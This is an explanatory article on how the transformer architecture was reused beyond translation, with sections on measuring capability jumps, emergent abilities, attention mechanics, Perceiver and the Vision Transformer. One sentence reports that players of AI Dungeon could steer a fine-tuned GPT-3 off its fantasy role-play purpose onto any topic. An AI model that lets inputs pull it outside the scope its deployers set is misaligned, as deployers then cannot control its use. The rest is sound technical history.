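# When AI architectures move between fields: how transformers and diffusion models were reused, and who saw it coming

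## What counts as a transfer, a jump and a surprise

A neural network's architecture specifies which operations the network applies to its input, and in what order. Researchers usually design an architecture for one kind of data, but a few architectures have later done well on very different data. The best-known example is the transformer, which its inventors published in 2017 for machine translation and other researchers have since used for images, computer code and proteins. Diffusion models, which generate pictures by learning to reverse the gradual addition of noise, took their mathematics from the physics of systems out of equilibrium. People often describe both developments as surprises. They may be right, but checking this requires knowing what moved, how far the advance departed from the earlier trend, and who had expected something else.

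### Networks, weights and benchmarks

A neural network is a program that turns one list of numbers into another through many layers of simple arithmetic. The input might be the brightness of every pixel in a photograph, and the output the probabilities of "cat" and "dog". Most of the arithmetic is multiplication by adjustable numbers called weights, or parameters, and a large model has billions of them. To set the weights, a training procedure repeatedly has the network make a prediction for an example, measures the error as a single number called the loss, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of models, that people specify how models learn but not what they learn. A benchmark is a fixed test with a score, used to compare systems from different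 years.

Before the transformer, researchers mostly used convolutional networks for images and recurrent networks for text. A convolutional network applies the same small filter at every position, so a pattern learnt in one corner of a picture can be detected anywhere else in it. A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a running summary of what came before. Each design has a built-in assumption about the data, called an inductive bias, such as that nearby pixels belong together or that a summary of the past is enough to deal with the next word. The assumption helps where it is true, but it may not be true in another field, which is the obvious reason to expect an architecture to transfer poorly.

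### What moves in a transfer

In an architecture transfer, researchers reuse a model's design but usually not its weights. They train it from scratch on a new kind of data, so a transformer for proteins starts out with no English in it. Transfer learning reuses the weights as well. A model that has already had long, general training (pre-training) is trained a little further on a new task (fine-tuning), and what it learnt before carries over. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) describes the video game AI Dungeon, whose makers had fine-tuned the language model GPT-3 for fantasy role-play. With the right inputs, players could still get the model to discuss any topic they liked.

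New abilities can also appear when developers keep the architecture and the kind of data but build a larger model. Nothing moves between fields in that case, yet observers can easily mistake the effect of size for the effect of design. GPT-3 did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suggested that the architecture might be the cause and proposed trying one that reads text in both directions. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) points out that Google's PaLM later beat chance without that redesign, once it had 540 billion parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion. People are at least as tempted to make the opposite mistake, and may credit a borrowed architecture with the whole gain when it arrives with more data and computing power.

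The transfer lag is the time between an architecture's publication and its first leading result in another field, meaning one that beats the field's own methods. A partly successful trial can come well before such a result, so measuring only up to the trial would understate the lag.

In *Exaptation*, Gould and Vrba (1982) coined the title word for a feature that evolved for one use, or for none, and that organisms later co-opted for another. In the scenario they discuss, feathers began as insulation, then helped a small predator catch insects, and only later served for flight. The word fits an architecture well if its designers built it for one narrow job and others found that it could do a different one. It fits poorly if the designers meant the architecture to be general from the start, since the later use is then part of the purpose. Gould and Vrba also contrast evolution with the way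 people consciously redesign tools for new roles. Engineers who move an architecture often redesign it too, changing how the data enters or what comes out. An architecture's original purpose is easier to establish than a biological feature's, because anyone can read the paper that introduced the architecture.

### Measuring a jump

A capability jump is a rise in measured performance well above what the earlier rate of progress predicts. One can measure its size by how many years the same rise would have taken at that earlier rate. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, describes a way to do this in *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, which it developed for the history of technology in general.

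Take an invented benchmark on which the best score has risen by 5 points a year. Two years after the last record, a new system scores 30 points higher. At the old rate one would have expected 10 points, so the surplus is 20, and 20 points at 5 a year are 4 years of progress. In general:

jump in years = (gain ÷ earlier yearly rate) − years elapsed

In this example, the result is 30 ÷ 5 − 2 = 4. Because of the subtraction, a field that stalls for a decade and then returns to its old trend in one step does not count as having jumped.

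AI Impacts would not list the invented case. It calls a discontinuity "substantial" if it represents at least ten years of progress and "large" if it represents at least a hundred. It reserves "robust" for cases where a researcher judges that the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to break with it. The ten-year and hundred-year thresholds suit ship sizes and building heights, which have centuries of records, but they are hard to meet on a benchmark scored from 0 to 100. At 5 points a year, a ten-year jump after a two-year gap requires a gain of 60 points, and on many tests the best score is already too high for that. A four-year jump can matter a good deal when the benchmark is only six years old.

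AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated in 2020) shows how common jumps were in 38 trends. Twenty contained at least one substantial discontinuity, and 15 contained at least one large one. Nuclear weapons raised explosive energy per unit of weight by as much as about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate, while the ratings of the best chess programs between 1984 and 2018 never jumped by more than ten years' progress. The researchers had picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so they treat these frequencies as a loose upper bound.

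The measure is only as reliable as the trend it is based on, and in machine learning that trend is often very short. AlexNet, a convolutional network, mislabelled 16.4% of the pictures in the 2012 ImageNet competition. Every team in the previous two years had mislabelled at least 25%. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* estimates this improvement at 3 years of progress on the raw error rate, 4 on the logarithm of the error rate and 6 on its reciprocal. Two earlier competitions are too few to show which of these scales gives the right trend.

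Other curves are worth trying because error rates have a floor. Cutting an error rate from 50% to 49% is probably much easier than cutting it from 2% to 1%, though both are drops of one percentage point. On any bounded scale, including the usual 0 to 100 accuracy score for predicted protein structures, equal steps may not mean equal progress. The division in the formula creates another problem. If the invented benchmark had been rising by half a point a year, the same 30-point gain would come out at 58 years. A very large jump can therefore reflect slow earlier progress in the field as much as an exceptional newcomer.

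### Metrics and the dispute over emergent abilities

The choice of metric caused the best-documented dispute about sudden progress in AI. That dispute was about jumps as model size increases, but the same problem applies to jumps from year to year.

Ganguli and colleagues present a paradox in how language models improve. As developers increase a model's size, its training data and the computing power used to train it, its average loss over a broad range of text falls along a smooth, predictable curve. Particular abilities are harder to predict and can improve abruptly. No version of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got even 1% of three-digit additions right, but the version with 13 billion got 8% right and the one with 175 billion got 80%. The paper compares this to weather, where a single day is harder to predict than a seasonal average. Each task is a tiny part of what a model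 does, so performance on it can change quickly without much effect on the average.

Wei and colleagues named the phenomenon and defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. They collected dozens of examples, but noted that a test can make slow improvement look sudden if it gives credit only when every character of a long answer is right. On six of their tasks, the loss was improving while the headline score was still near chance. They considered strict scoring an incomplete explanation because the same pattern appeared on classification tasks, where an answer can't be partly right.

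A year later Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, turned that caveat into the main explanation. Suppose a model gets each digit of an answer right with probability *p*, and *p* rises smoothly with model size. If the answer has *L* digits and all must be right, the chance of success is roughly *p*<sup>*L*</sup>. This treats the digits as independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues concede is not quite true. For a five-digit answer, a rise in *p* from 0.5 to 0.7 lifts the score from 3% to 17%, and an equal rise from 0.7 to 0.9 lifts it to 59%. Counting the same models' wrong digits instead gives an average of 2.5, then 1.5, then 0.5, which is a straight line.

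They tested this on GPT-3 with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they scored the same outputs by the number of wrong digits, the jumps became gradual improvements. When they kept the strict metric but added many more test questions, the small models scored above zero, because a short test cannot detect a success rate of one in a thousand. In BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests for language models, they found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under one of just two metrics. These give credit only for an exact match or only when the model ranks the correct option first.

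This is strong evidence about those cases, but later work has found sharp changes that remain when the metric is changed. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) rescored two multiple-choice benchmarks with continuous measures, including the probability that the model gave to the correct option. Performance still rose sharply only once the pre-training loss had dropped below a certain level. That rule has exceptions, and *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, cites two models with matching average prediction quality but very different abilities. Barez and colleagues conclude that metric choice explains some of the reported cases but not all, since researchers have also seen abrupt transitions in continuous scores and in models' internal representations.

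The biggest change is that forecasters can now do more with the smoother scores. According to *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026), a large controlled experiment called DataDecide made five common benchmarks more than 80% predictable from runs that used 0.01% of the target computing power, if researchers scored them with continuous measures. So a user, who needs the whole sum to be right, may see a jump on a pass-or-fail score where a forecaster tracking a continuous score sees none. Anyone who claims a jump should at least say which score it is on and whether a continuous version shows it too. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends further checks, such as separating easy questions from hard ones, since mixing them can also create an apparent threshold.

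### Surprise, and whose

A capability surprise is a capability that arrives earlier than a named group of people expected. The group has to be named because the same event can surprise biologists but not engineers, or the reverse. The inventors of an architecture know what they hoped for and which experiments they had already run. Experts in the receiving field know why their problem is hard, but may know nothing about the new design until it outperforms their methods. Outside forecasters mostly see published scores and trends.

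An expectation also has to come before the event. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which proposes prediction as a research area of its own, distinguishes explaining an outcome afterwards from anticipating it, and lists who predicts and how far ahead among the things that vary from case to case. Explanations are easy to produce once the result is known. People who know the outcome find it hard to reconstruct how uncertain they were, and those who guessed right have more reason to bring it up. A statement in a dated paper or survey doesn't change with hindsight. The remark about GPT-3's architecture is useful because its developers published it in 2020, before anyone knew what a larger model would do, so readers can now compare it with the outcome.

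Dated statements also have faults. Researchers often end a paper with a list of fields where their method might help, so one correct guess proves little unless someone also counts the wrong ones. An expert who said nothing about transformers in 2018 was not predicting that they would fail. The best evidence is a forecast with a date and a probability, but for most architecture transfers nobody seems to have made one.

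Whether progress was sudden and whether people foresaw it are separate questions, which gives four combinations.

| | The group foresaw it | The group did not foresee it |
|---|---|---|
| **Sudden** (well above the earlier trend) | A planned leap: the size and rough date were known to those involved | A break in the trend that caught the group out |
| **Gradual** (on or near the earlier trend) | Ordinary progress | Steady progress that the group was not watching, or did not believe would continue |

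The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, was a jump that need not have surprised anyone close to it, because laying it took deliberate planning. AI Impacts estimates that it advanced the speed of sending a message across the ocean by more than 2,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. Gradual progress that nobody foresaw is easily mistaken for a jump, because the two feel the same from outside. GPT-3's four-digit addition could be classed as either, depending on whether one counts correct answers or wrong digits. The distinction matters because tracking a suitable score would have given warning of gradual progress. If progress was sudden on every reasonable score, the warning would have had to come from some understanding of the design itself.

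## How the transformer works and why it accepts many kinds of data

In June 2017, eight researchers at Google published the transformer, which they hoped would improve on the leading translation systems. Many of those systems were recurrent networks, often with attention, which gave the network direct access to any word of the source sentence so it did not have to rely on its running summary. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) dropped the recurrent network and kept the attention. The resulting design is fairly simple, and following a single layer shows most of what makes it portable.

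### One layer, step by step

A transformer takes in a list of tokens. In the English-German system these were words and pieces of words, from a vocabulary of about 37,000. The model first looks up each input token in a table that holds one vector (a list of numbers) for every token in the vocabulary. In the base version of the 2017 model each vector has 512 numbers, which training adjusts along with the other weights.

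The later steps take no account of order, so without some correction "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" would amount to the same input. The designers' solution was to add to each token's vector a second vector, the positional encoding, which depends only on where the token stands:

PE(*pos*, 2*i*) = sin(*pos* ÷ 10000<sup>2*i*/*d*</sup>)

PE(*pos*, 2*i*+1) = cos(*pos* ÷ 10000<sup>2*i*/*d*</sup>)

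Here *pos* is the position in the sentence, *d* is the vector length (512) and *i* counts off pairs of entries. The early entries change quickly from one position to the next and the late ones very slowly, like the second and hour hands of a clock. Vaswani and colleagues chose these waves because they thought the model could then easily learn relations such as "three words back", but position vectors learnt during training did almost exactly as well.

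The model then multiplies each token's vector by three weight matrices, which gives three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. The terms are familiar from databases, where a query picks out the entry with the matching key and returns its value. Attention does this by degrees. Each token's output is a weighted average of all the tokens' values, and a value gets more weight if its key fits the token's query well. With the queries, keys and values of all the tokens stacked into matrices *Q*, *K* and *V*, the whole operation is

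Attention(*Q*, *K*, *V*) = softmax(*QK*<sup>T</sup> ÷ √*d*<sub>k</sub>) *V*

*QK*<sup>T</sup> contains the dot product of every query with every key, calculated by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the results. The model divides these scores by the square root of *d*<sub>k</sub>, the number of entries in a key. For each query, softmax then raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the sum of the results, so the weights are positive and add up to 1.

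In an invented example, the tokens "the", "cat" and "slept" each have a key of length 4 and a value of length 2, and the query for "slept" is (1, 0, 1, 1).

| Token | Key | Query · key | Divided by √4 | *e* to that power | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | (10, 0) |
| cat | (2, 0, 1, 1) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 | (0, 10) |
| slept | (1, 0, 0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 | (5, 5) |

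The output for "slept" is 0.09 × (10, 0) + 0.67 × (0, 10) + 0.24 × (5, 5), or about (2.1, 7.9). Two thirds of the weight falls on "cat", which would make sense for a verb and its subject, though in a real model nobody assigns such roles, and any that emerge come from training. "The" and "cat" have their own queries, and the model computes all three outputs at once. Without the division by √4, "cat" would get 87% of the weight, and with much longer vectors one token would often get nearly all of it. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that training then makes little progress, because small changes to the model's parameters hardly alter the result.

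A single average blurs together different kinds of relation between words, so the base model runs eight of these operations, called "heads", in parallel. Each head has its own matrices, and the model joins their results. With only one head, translation quality was 0.9 points lower than with the best setting.

After attention comes a small feed-forward network, which processes each token's vector separately:

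FFN(*x*) = max(0, *xW*<sub>1</sub> + *b*<sub>1</sub>) *W*<sub>2</sub> + *b*<sub>2</sub>

The feed-forward step expands each token's 512 numbers to 2,048, sets the negative ones to zero and shrinks the result back to 512. Information passes between tokens only in the attention step. After each step, the model adds the step's input back to its output and rescales the sum, which helps keep a deep stack of layers trainable.

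The 2017 model has a stack of six such layers to encode the source sentence and a second stack of six to write the translation, one token at a time. The layers in the second stack have an extra attention step, with queries from the translation so far and keys and values from the source. These layers also mask later tokens by setting their scores to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero. During training, when the full translation is available, this prevents the model from copying the token it is supposed to predict. Many later transformers, including the GPT series, use only one of the two stacks.

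### What it achieved in 2017

The main test was translation, scored by BLEU, which rates a translation from 0 to 100 by how many short word sequences it shares with a human one. In the English-to-German results below, an ensemble is a set of models whose predictions the developers combine.

| System | BLEU | Estimated training cost (10<sup>18</sup> operations) |
|---|---|---|
| ConvS2S (convolutional) | 25.16 | 9.6 |
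| Mixture of experts (recurrent) | 26.03 | 20 |
| Google's recurrent system, ensemble | 26.30 | 180 |
| ConvS2S, ensemble | 26.36 | 77 |
| Transformer, base | 27.3 | 3.3 |
| Transformer, big | 28.4 | 23 |

The big model scored 41.0 on English-to-French translation (41.8 in a later version of the paper), against 40.56 for the best earlier single model. The gain in quality was clear but not enormous, and the saving in computation was more striking. The base model beat the best ensemble on German with less than a twentieth of the computation, after 12 hours of training on eight graphics processors. The computation figures are rough because Vaswani and colleagues multiplied training time by an assumed speed for each type of processor.

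They also tried the model on English parsing, which means working out the tree of phrases that makes up a sentence. With few changes to its settings and only about 40,000 training sentences, the transformer scored 91.3 out of 100 on a measure of correctly identified phrases. An earlier recurrent network of the kind used for translation had scored 88.3, and the best specialised parser trained on the same data had scored 91.7. With about 17 million more sentences, the transformer reached 92.7, behind two earlier systems at 93.0 and 93.3. This was a good result for a translation model with so little adjustment, but it was weak evidence that the transformer would work on pictures or proteins, because parsing still starts with a sequence of English words.

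### Why other data fit

The attention formula does not depend on the order of the tokens or on a grid. In the example above, listing "cat" before "the" would swap two rows of the table but leave the output for "slept" unchanged. Information about position comes only from the added vectors, which a developer can compute from two coordinates for a picture, or three for a video, without changing the layers. A transformer can process any data that can be cut into pieces and converted into vectors of the right length, one for each piece.

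Convolutional and recurrent networks are harder to adapt to new kinds of data than transformers because their calculations assume that the data has a particular structure. A convolutional filter for 3 × 3 blocks of pixels combines each pixel with its neighbours, but it is not obvious which atoms in a list should count as neighbours. Developers have often redesigned the filter for new kinds of data, but each redesign has required a research project.

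Vaswani and colleagues gave three reasons for preferring attention, none of them about portability. One was that attention requires fewer sequential steps. A recurrent network needs *n* sequential steps to process *n* tokens, while an attention layer processes all the tokens together, which suits graphics processors built to do many multiplications at once. Another was that attention connects any two tokens in one step. In a recurrent network, a signal from the first word has to pass through every word in between to reach the last, and such long chains are hard to train.

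The remaining reason was computation per layer, where attention's advantage depends on the length of the input. Attention compares every token with every other, so its computation grows roughly as *n*<sup>2</sup>*d*, against *nd*<sup>2</sup> for a recurrent layer, where *n* is the number of tokens and *d* is the length of each token's vector. For a 50-token sentence with vectors of 512 numbers, attention needs about a tenth as much computation as a recurrent layer. For a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels with one token per pixel, *n* is 50,176, there are 2.5 billion pairs, and attention needs about a hundred times as much computation as a recurrent layer. One second of ordinary digital sound has about as many samples as that photograph has pixels. A transformer can accept almost any data in principle, but someone has to find a way to divide the data into few enough tokens, and much of the work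 in later transfers went into that.

Because a transformer has few built-in assumptions, it also needs more training data. It has to learn from examples what a convolutional network already assumes about nearby pixels. *Pretrained Transformers As Universal Computation Engines* (Lu, Abbeel and colleagues, 2021) cites results on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, with every pixel treated as a separate token. After training on 50,000 pictures or fewer, a three-layer transformer classified 70% of the training pictures correctly but only 42% of new ones. Linformer, a variant whose attention needs less computation, scored 97% and 39%. Both models had largely memorised their examples. In fields with little data, this could cancel the benefit of flexibility.

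### What its inventors expected

Vaswani and colleagues wrote at the end of the 2017 paper that they planned to apply the model to other tasks and to extend it to "input and output modalities other than text", naming images, audio and video but not proteins. They expected to need a restricted form of attention for such large inputs, so they had also seen the problem that attention's computation grows quadratically with input length. The title of an early design document, "Transformers: Iterative Self-Attention and Processing for Various Tasks", suggests that they had this ambition before they had results. The transformer is therefore a poor example of exaptation in Gould and Vrba's sense, at least for images and sound, because its designers intended it for more than the translation tasks they tested it on.

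The plans came with no dates or expected scores, so what the team built next is better evidence of what it believed. Four days after the transformer paper, seven of its eight authors released *One Model To Learn Them All* (Kaiser, Gomez and colleagues, 2017). They trained a single network, called MultiModel, on eight tasks at once: speech recognition, image classification, image captioning, parsing and four directions of translation. It worked on all of them, though well below the best specialised systems. On ImageNet, the right label was among its top five predictions for 86% of pictures, against 95% for the leading model. Its English-French translation scored 30.5 BLEU, against 40.5.

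MultiModel, sometimes described as an early multimodal transformer, combined convolutions, attention and "mixture-of-experts" layers, which send each input through a few of many small networks. Images first went through a separate convolutional network. When Kaiser and colleagues removed the attention, per-word accuracy on English-French translation fell from 76% to 72%, while accuracy on ImageNet stayed at 67%. They concluded that attention was far more important for language than for images. The ImageNet result only shows that attention added nothing to a network that already had convolutions. Still, the conclusion records what most of the transformer's inventors thought at the time, and it suggests they did not expect attention to replace convolution in vision. They seem to have expected general-purpose models built from several kinds of part.

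One result from Kaiser and colleagues fits the later history fairly well. Training on ImageNet alongside parsing raised the share of perfectly parsed sentences from 11.7% to 12.7%, although images have no obvious bearing on grammar. They guessed that the two tasks share some basic computations.

Later interviews are more dramatic. In Stephen Marche's *New Yorker* feature, which Radical Ventures republished in part, Vaswani tells Aidan Gomez late one night in spring 2017 that their work will be a huge deal. Gomez, then a 20-year-old intern, replies that it is just machine translation. This story was recalled after the transformer had become famous, and Radical Ventures is an investor in the company Gomez now runs, so it deserves less weight than the two papers. Still, the team could plausibly have disagreed. By other later accounts, their colleague Jakob Uszkoreit had suspected that attention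 without recurrence would be enough for translation, and his father, a well-known computational linguist, doubted even that.

### Perceiver: one design for several senses

Jaegle, Gimeno and colleagues (2021) at DeepMind tested the generality of attention more directly. In *Perceiver*, they wanted a model that could take in every pixel of a photograph, or raw sound, with essentially no change to the architecture. In ordinary attention, the number of comparisons grows with the square of the input size. To avoid this, they gave the model a small fixed set of extra vectors, 512 for ImageNet. When the model reads an image, only these vectors supply queries, and the pixels supply the keys and values. For an image of 50,176 pixels, this takes about 26 million comparisons (50,176 × 512) instead of the 2.5 billion that ordinary attention needs. An ordinary transformer then processes the 512 vectors,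 and the model reads the pixels again several times for more detail.

The Perceiver labelled 78.0% of ImageNet pictures correctly. This was about as good as the standard convolutional network ResNet-50, which had scored 77.6%, and a vision transformer that cuts pictures into patches, which had scored 77.9%. It was well below the best model trained only on ImageNet, which had scored 86.5%.

Jaegle and colleagues then attached to each pixel a record of its true position and shuffled the pixels in the same way in every picture. This kept all the information but broke up the groups of neighboring pixels that a convolution relies on. ResNet-50, retrained with the same position records, fell from 73.5% to 39.4%. The vision transformer, which uses one convolution to cut its patches, fell from 76.7% to 61.7%. The Perceiver stayed at 78.0%, which was mathematically guaranteed because its attention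 ignores order. The drops in the other two models show how much of their performance depends on the pixel grid.

The position records still encoded the picture's two-dimensional layout. When Jaegle and colleagues replaced them with position vectors that the model had to learn, accuracy fell to 70.9%. Part of that drop may have another cause, since training had become unstable and they had to use a version that took in the picture only once.

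The pattern was similar with other data. The Perceiver scored 38.4 out of 100 at recognising sounds, above most convolutional networks but below the best one, which scored 43.1. It correctly identified 85.7% of objects from about 2,000 points in space, compared with 66.3% for ResNet-50 and 91.9% for a specialised model with hand-designed geometric features. The object dataset has fewer than 10,000 training examples, so one would expect built-in knowledge to help. Jaegle and colleagues report that they made many of their design decisions to limit overfitting.

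The first Perceiver could only classify its input. *Perceiver IO* (Jaegle, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021) extended it to outputs of any shape by adding a query for each item of output, such as one pixel or one missing word. The new version set a record on a benchmark for optical flow, which is the task of estimating how each point moves between two video frames. It also scored 81.0 on GLUE, a set of language tests, using raw bytes as input. The transformer BERT scored 81.1 with text cut into tokens in the usual way, but only 71.5 with bytes and a similar amount of computation. This comparison suggests that tokens are partly a way of saving computation.

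Both Perceivers are modified transformers, because the 2017 design could not have processed these inputs whole. They are therefore good evidence that attention is general, but weaker evidence that the original architecture is.

### The frozen language model

In 2021, Lu and colleagues took GPT-2, a transformer that OpenAI had trained on English text, and froze its attention and feed-forward layers. They then trained only the input and output layers, the position vectors and some rescaling factors, which together made up about 0.086% of the model. If the resulting model could classify pictures, the computations GPT-2 had learnt from language would have to be useful for much else.

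Lu and colleagues tested the frozen model on seven tasks, and on most of them it came close to transformers trained in full. It solved two puzzles involving strings of bits perfectly. It classified 98.0% of handwritten digits correctly, compared with 99.1% for a fully trained transformer, and identified the correct fold, out of 1,195 possible folds, for 12.7% of proteins, compared with 9%. On CIFAR-10, a large frozen model scored 72.1%, compared with 70.3% for full training. They suggested that the attention layers of a language model might be suited to "efficient universal computation".

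Within months Rothermel, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Sweep your Learning Rate under the Rug*, showed that the central comparison was unsound. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights, and Lu and colleagues had used a single value, 0.001, for nearly all their own runs. That value happens to lie just below the point where full training breaks down. Rothermel and colleagues reran four of the tasks with learning rates from 0.000001 to 0.01 and kept the best for each setting. They also repaired the data for ListOps, a test of nested operations on digits, where the original code had cut long problems short and dropped the closing brackets. These are their accuracies in percent:

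| What they trained | ListOps | Digits | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, one pixel per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen, random weights | 38.9 | 98.0 | 61.8 | 44.2 |
| Frozen, language weights | 46.1 | 98.5 | 66.3 | 54.7 |
| Everything, from random weights | 57.6 | 98.7 | 77.8 | 62.0 |
| Everything, from language weights | 56.3 | 99.0 | 77.7 | 67.8 |

Full training wins on every task, and by a wide margin on all but the digits, which contradicts the claim that a frozen language model can match it. But among the frozen models, those with language weights always beat those with random weights, so something GPT-2 learnt from text is useful for pictures. When the whole network is trained, starting from language weights clearly helps in only one column, where the pictures arrive as a long string of single pixels. How far such weights carry over remained an open question, and *Learning Modality Knowledge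 Alignment for Cross-Modality Transfer* (2024) still treats the idea of a pre-trained model as a universal encoder as an assumption that needs testing.

One of Lu and colleagues' less-noticed experiments is the most relevant to architecture transfer. They compared a transformer whose random weights were frozen with a frozen random LSTM, the usual kind of recurrent network. The transformer scored 61.7% on CIFAR-10. The LSTM scored 34.4%, or 43.5% after they gave it more layers, position vectors and, as in a transformer, connections that add each step's input back to its output. Neither network had been trained before its weights were frozen, so the difference presumably comes from the design. Rothermel and colleagues got almost the same score for the transformer after tuning the learning rate. They did not rerun the LSTM, whose score may also have been affected by the untuned learning rate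 in the original experiment.

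## From sentences to images

The inventors of the transformer named images as a next step in 2017, but it took more than three years for a transformer to match the best convolutional networks at image recognition. In the meantime, researchers had partial successes, mostly with designs that kept some convolution or restricted the attention. The Vision Transformer of October 2020 finally worked on ordinary photographs. It was simpler than most of its predecessors but needed far more training images.

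### Attempts before the Vision Transformer

Five of the transformer's eight inventors worked on an early attempt, *Image Transformer* (Parmar, Vaswani and colleagues, 2018). It trained a transformer to generate pictures one colour value at a time, much as a language model writes one word at a time. Even a picture of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 such values, too many for full attention, so the team restricted attention, as they had foreseen in 2017. The model worked through the picture in blocks of 256 values, and each block could draw only on itself and on values generated shortly before, 512 in all.

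Parmar and colleagues measured success by the average number of bits needed to record one colour value using the model's predictions. A raw value takes 8 bits. On small versions of ImageNet pictures, the Image Transformer lowered the best published figure from 3.83 to 3.77. By this measure, the transfer lag was only about a year. The improvement was small, though, and the measure excludes generative adversarial networks, a rival method that made sharper pictures but assigns them no probability.

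Recognition took longer, and researchers began by adding attention to convolutional networks. *Attention Augmented Convolutional Networks* (2019) reports that combining the two worked best, although networks that used only attention did only slightly worse than convolutional ones. Two months later, in *Stand-Alone Self-Attention in Vision Models*, Ramachandran, Parmar and colleagues (2019) replaced every filter wider than one pixel in the standard network ResNet-50 with attention over a small neighbourhood, usually 7 × 7. Accuracy on ImageNet rose from 76.9% to 77.6%, with 12% fewer arithmetic operations. The new network still ran more slowly, because nobody had written fast software for this kind of attention.

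Ramachandran and colleagues also found that convolution worked better in the early layers, where a single pixel carries little information, and attention worked better in the later ones. They recommended combining the two. Vaswani and Parmar were joint first authors, so two of the transformer's inventors were still recommending a hybrid for vision in mid-2019.

Cordonnier, Loukas and Jaggi (2019), in *On the Relationship between Self-Attention and Convolutional Layers*, came closest to the eventual solution. They proved that an attention layer with enough heads can imitate any convolutional layer. For a 3 × 3 filter it needs nine heads, each attending to one of the nine positions. They then trained a network of attention layers on CIFAR-10, merging each 2 × 2 block of pixels into one token, and found that many heads learned to attend to positions in a grid around each pixel. The best version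 scored 93.8%, the same as the small convolutional network ResNet18, but used about six times the computation. Attention in that version depended only on the tokens' positions, not their content. A version that also used the content, as a language transformer does, scored 87.1%. The method needed too much memory to work on larger pictures.

OpenAI, by contrast, kept its language model almost intact. In *Generative Pretraining from Pixels* (2020), Chen, Radford and colleagues trained the GPT-2 architecture to predict the next pixel, without building in the two-dimensional structure of pictures. They shrank the pictures to 64 × 64 pixels or less and reduced the colours to a palette of 512, so that each pixel took one token instead of three. The largest model had 6.8 billion parameters. They trained it without labels, froze it, and fitted a simple classifier to its internal features. The classifier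 labelled 72.0% of ImageNet pictures correctly. The best convolutional rival scored 76.5% on the same test with 375 million parameters.

The main obstacle was computing time. In *Image GPT*, the web page that accompanied the paper, OpenAI estimates that a smaller version took about 2,500 days on one graphics processor, against 70 for a convolutional model of similar performance. OpenAI described the project as a proof of concept and ruled out practical use in vision. It also suggested that a transformer with enough computing power might eventually learn good features in many fields.

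### Cutting the picture into patches

Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words*, changed the tokens and left nearly everything else alone. Their Vision Transformer (ViT) cuts a picture into square patches and treats each patch as a word. The saving is easy to calculate for a picture of 224 × 224 pixels:

| One token for each | Tokens | Comparisons (tokens squared) |
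|---|---|---|
| Pixel | 50,176 | about 2.5 billion |
| 2 × 2 patch, as in Cordonnier and colleagues | 12,544 | about 157 million |
| 16 × 16 patch, as in ViT | 196 | about 38,000 |

A 16 × 16 patch with three colour values per pixel is a list of 768 numbers. The model multiplies this list by a trained matrix to get a vector of the right length, then adds a learnt position vector. It also adds an extra token, which corresponds to no part of the picture, to the 196 patches. After the last layer, a classifier predicts the label from that token's vector alone. The layers in between are the same as those of an ordinary language transformer. Dosovitskiy and colleagues took the dimensions of their two smaller models directly from BERT, Google's language model, and added a larger one, ViT-Huge, with 632 million parameters.

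The model receives the patches in reading order, with no information about which ones lie above or below each other. Adding row and column coordinates did not help. In a quick test with few labelled examples, accuracy was 64.2% with simple numbering, 64.0% with coordinates and 61.4% with no positions. After training, patches in the same row or column had similar position vectors, so the model had learned the grid layout without being given coordinates.

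Large patches made full attention practical, so ViT could use the fast software that already existed for language models. Earlier designs had kept tokens small and limited which ones could attend to each other, and many of those designs needed complicated engineering to run well on AI chips. Smaller patches preserve more detail but require more computation. ViT-Large scored 84.4% on ImageNet with patches of 32 × 32 pixels and 86.3% with patches of 16 × 16, but the version with smaller patches took four times as much computation to train.

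### The amount of data reversed the ranking

When Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained ViT only on ImageNet, convolutional networks of similar size beat it by a few percentage points. They then repeated the pre-training on two larger collections: ImageNet-21k, a public superset of ImageNet, and JFT-300M, a private Google collection. After each round they fine-tuned the models on ImageNet and tested them there. These are the accuracies in percent:

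| Pre-training data | Pictures | ViT-Base | ViT-Large | ViT-Huge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1.3 million | 77.9 | 76.5 | – |
| ImageNet-21k | 14 million | 84.0 | 85.2 | 85.1 |
| JFT-300M | 303 million | 84.2 | 87.1 | 88.0 |

When trained on the smallest collection, larger models performed worse. On the largest, ViT-Large gained 3 points over ViT-Base, and ViT-Huge gained nearly another point. The team's convolutional networks, called BiT, outperformed ViT after training on ImageNet but did worse than ViT after training on the larger collections.

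The three collections differ in more than size, so the team also trained on random subsets of JFT with identical settings. A small ViT did much worse than ResNet-50, a convolutional network that runs at about the same speed, when trained on 9 million pictures, but better with 90 million or more. A larger pair of models showed the same reversal. This is good evidence that the amount of data caused the reversal, at least under that training procedure.

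The reversal is consistent with the transformer's lack of built-in assumptions about images. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that some heads in the trained model's lowest layers attended only to nearby patches, much as an early convolutional layer would, while others attended to most of the image. With enough data, learning when nearby pixels matter may work better than building in the assumption that they always do.

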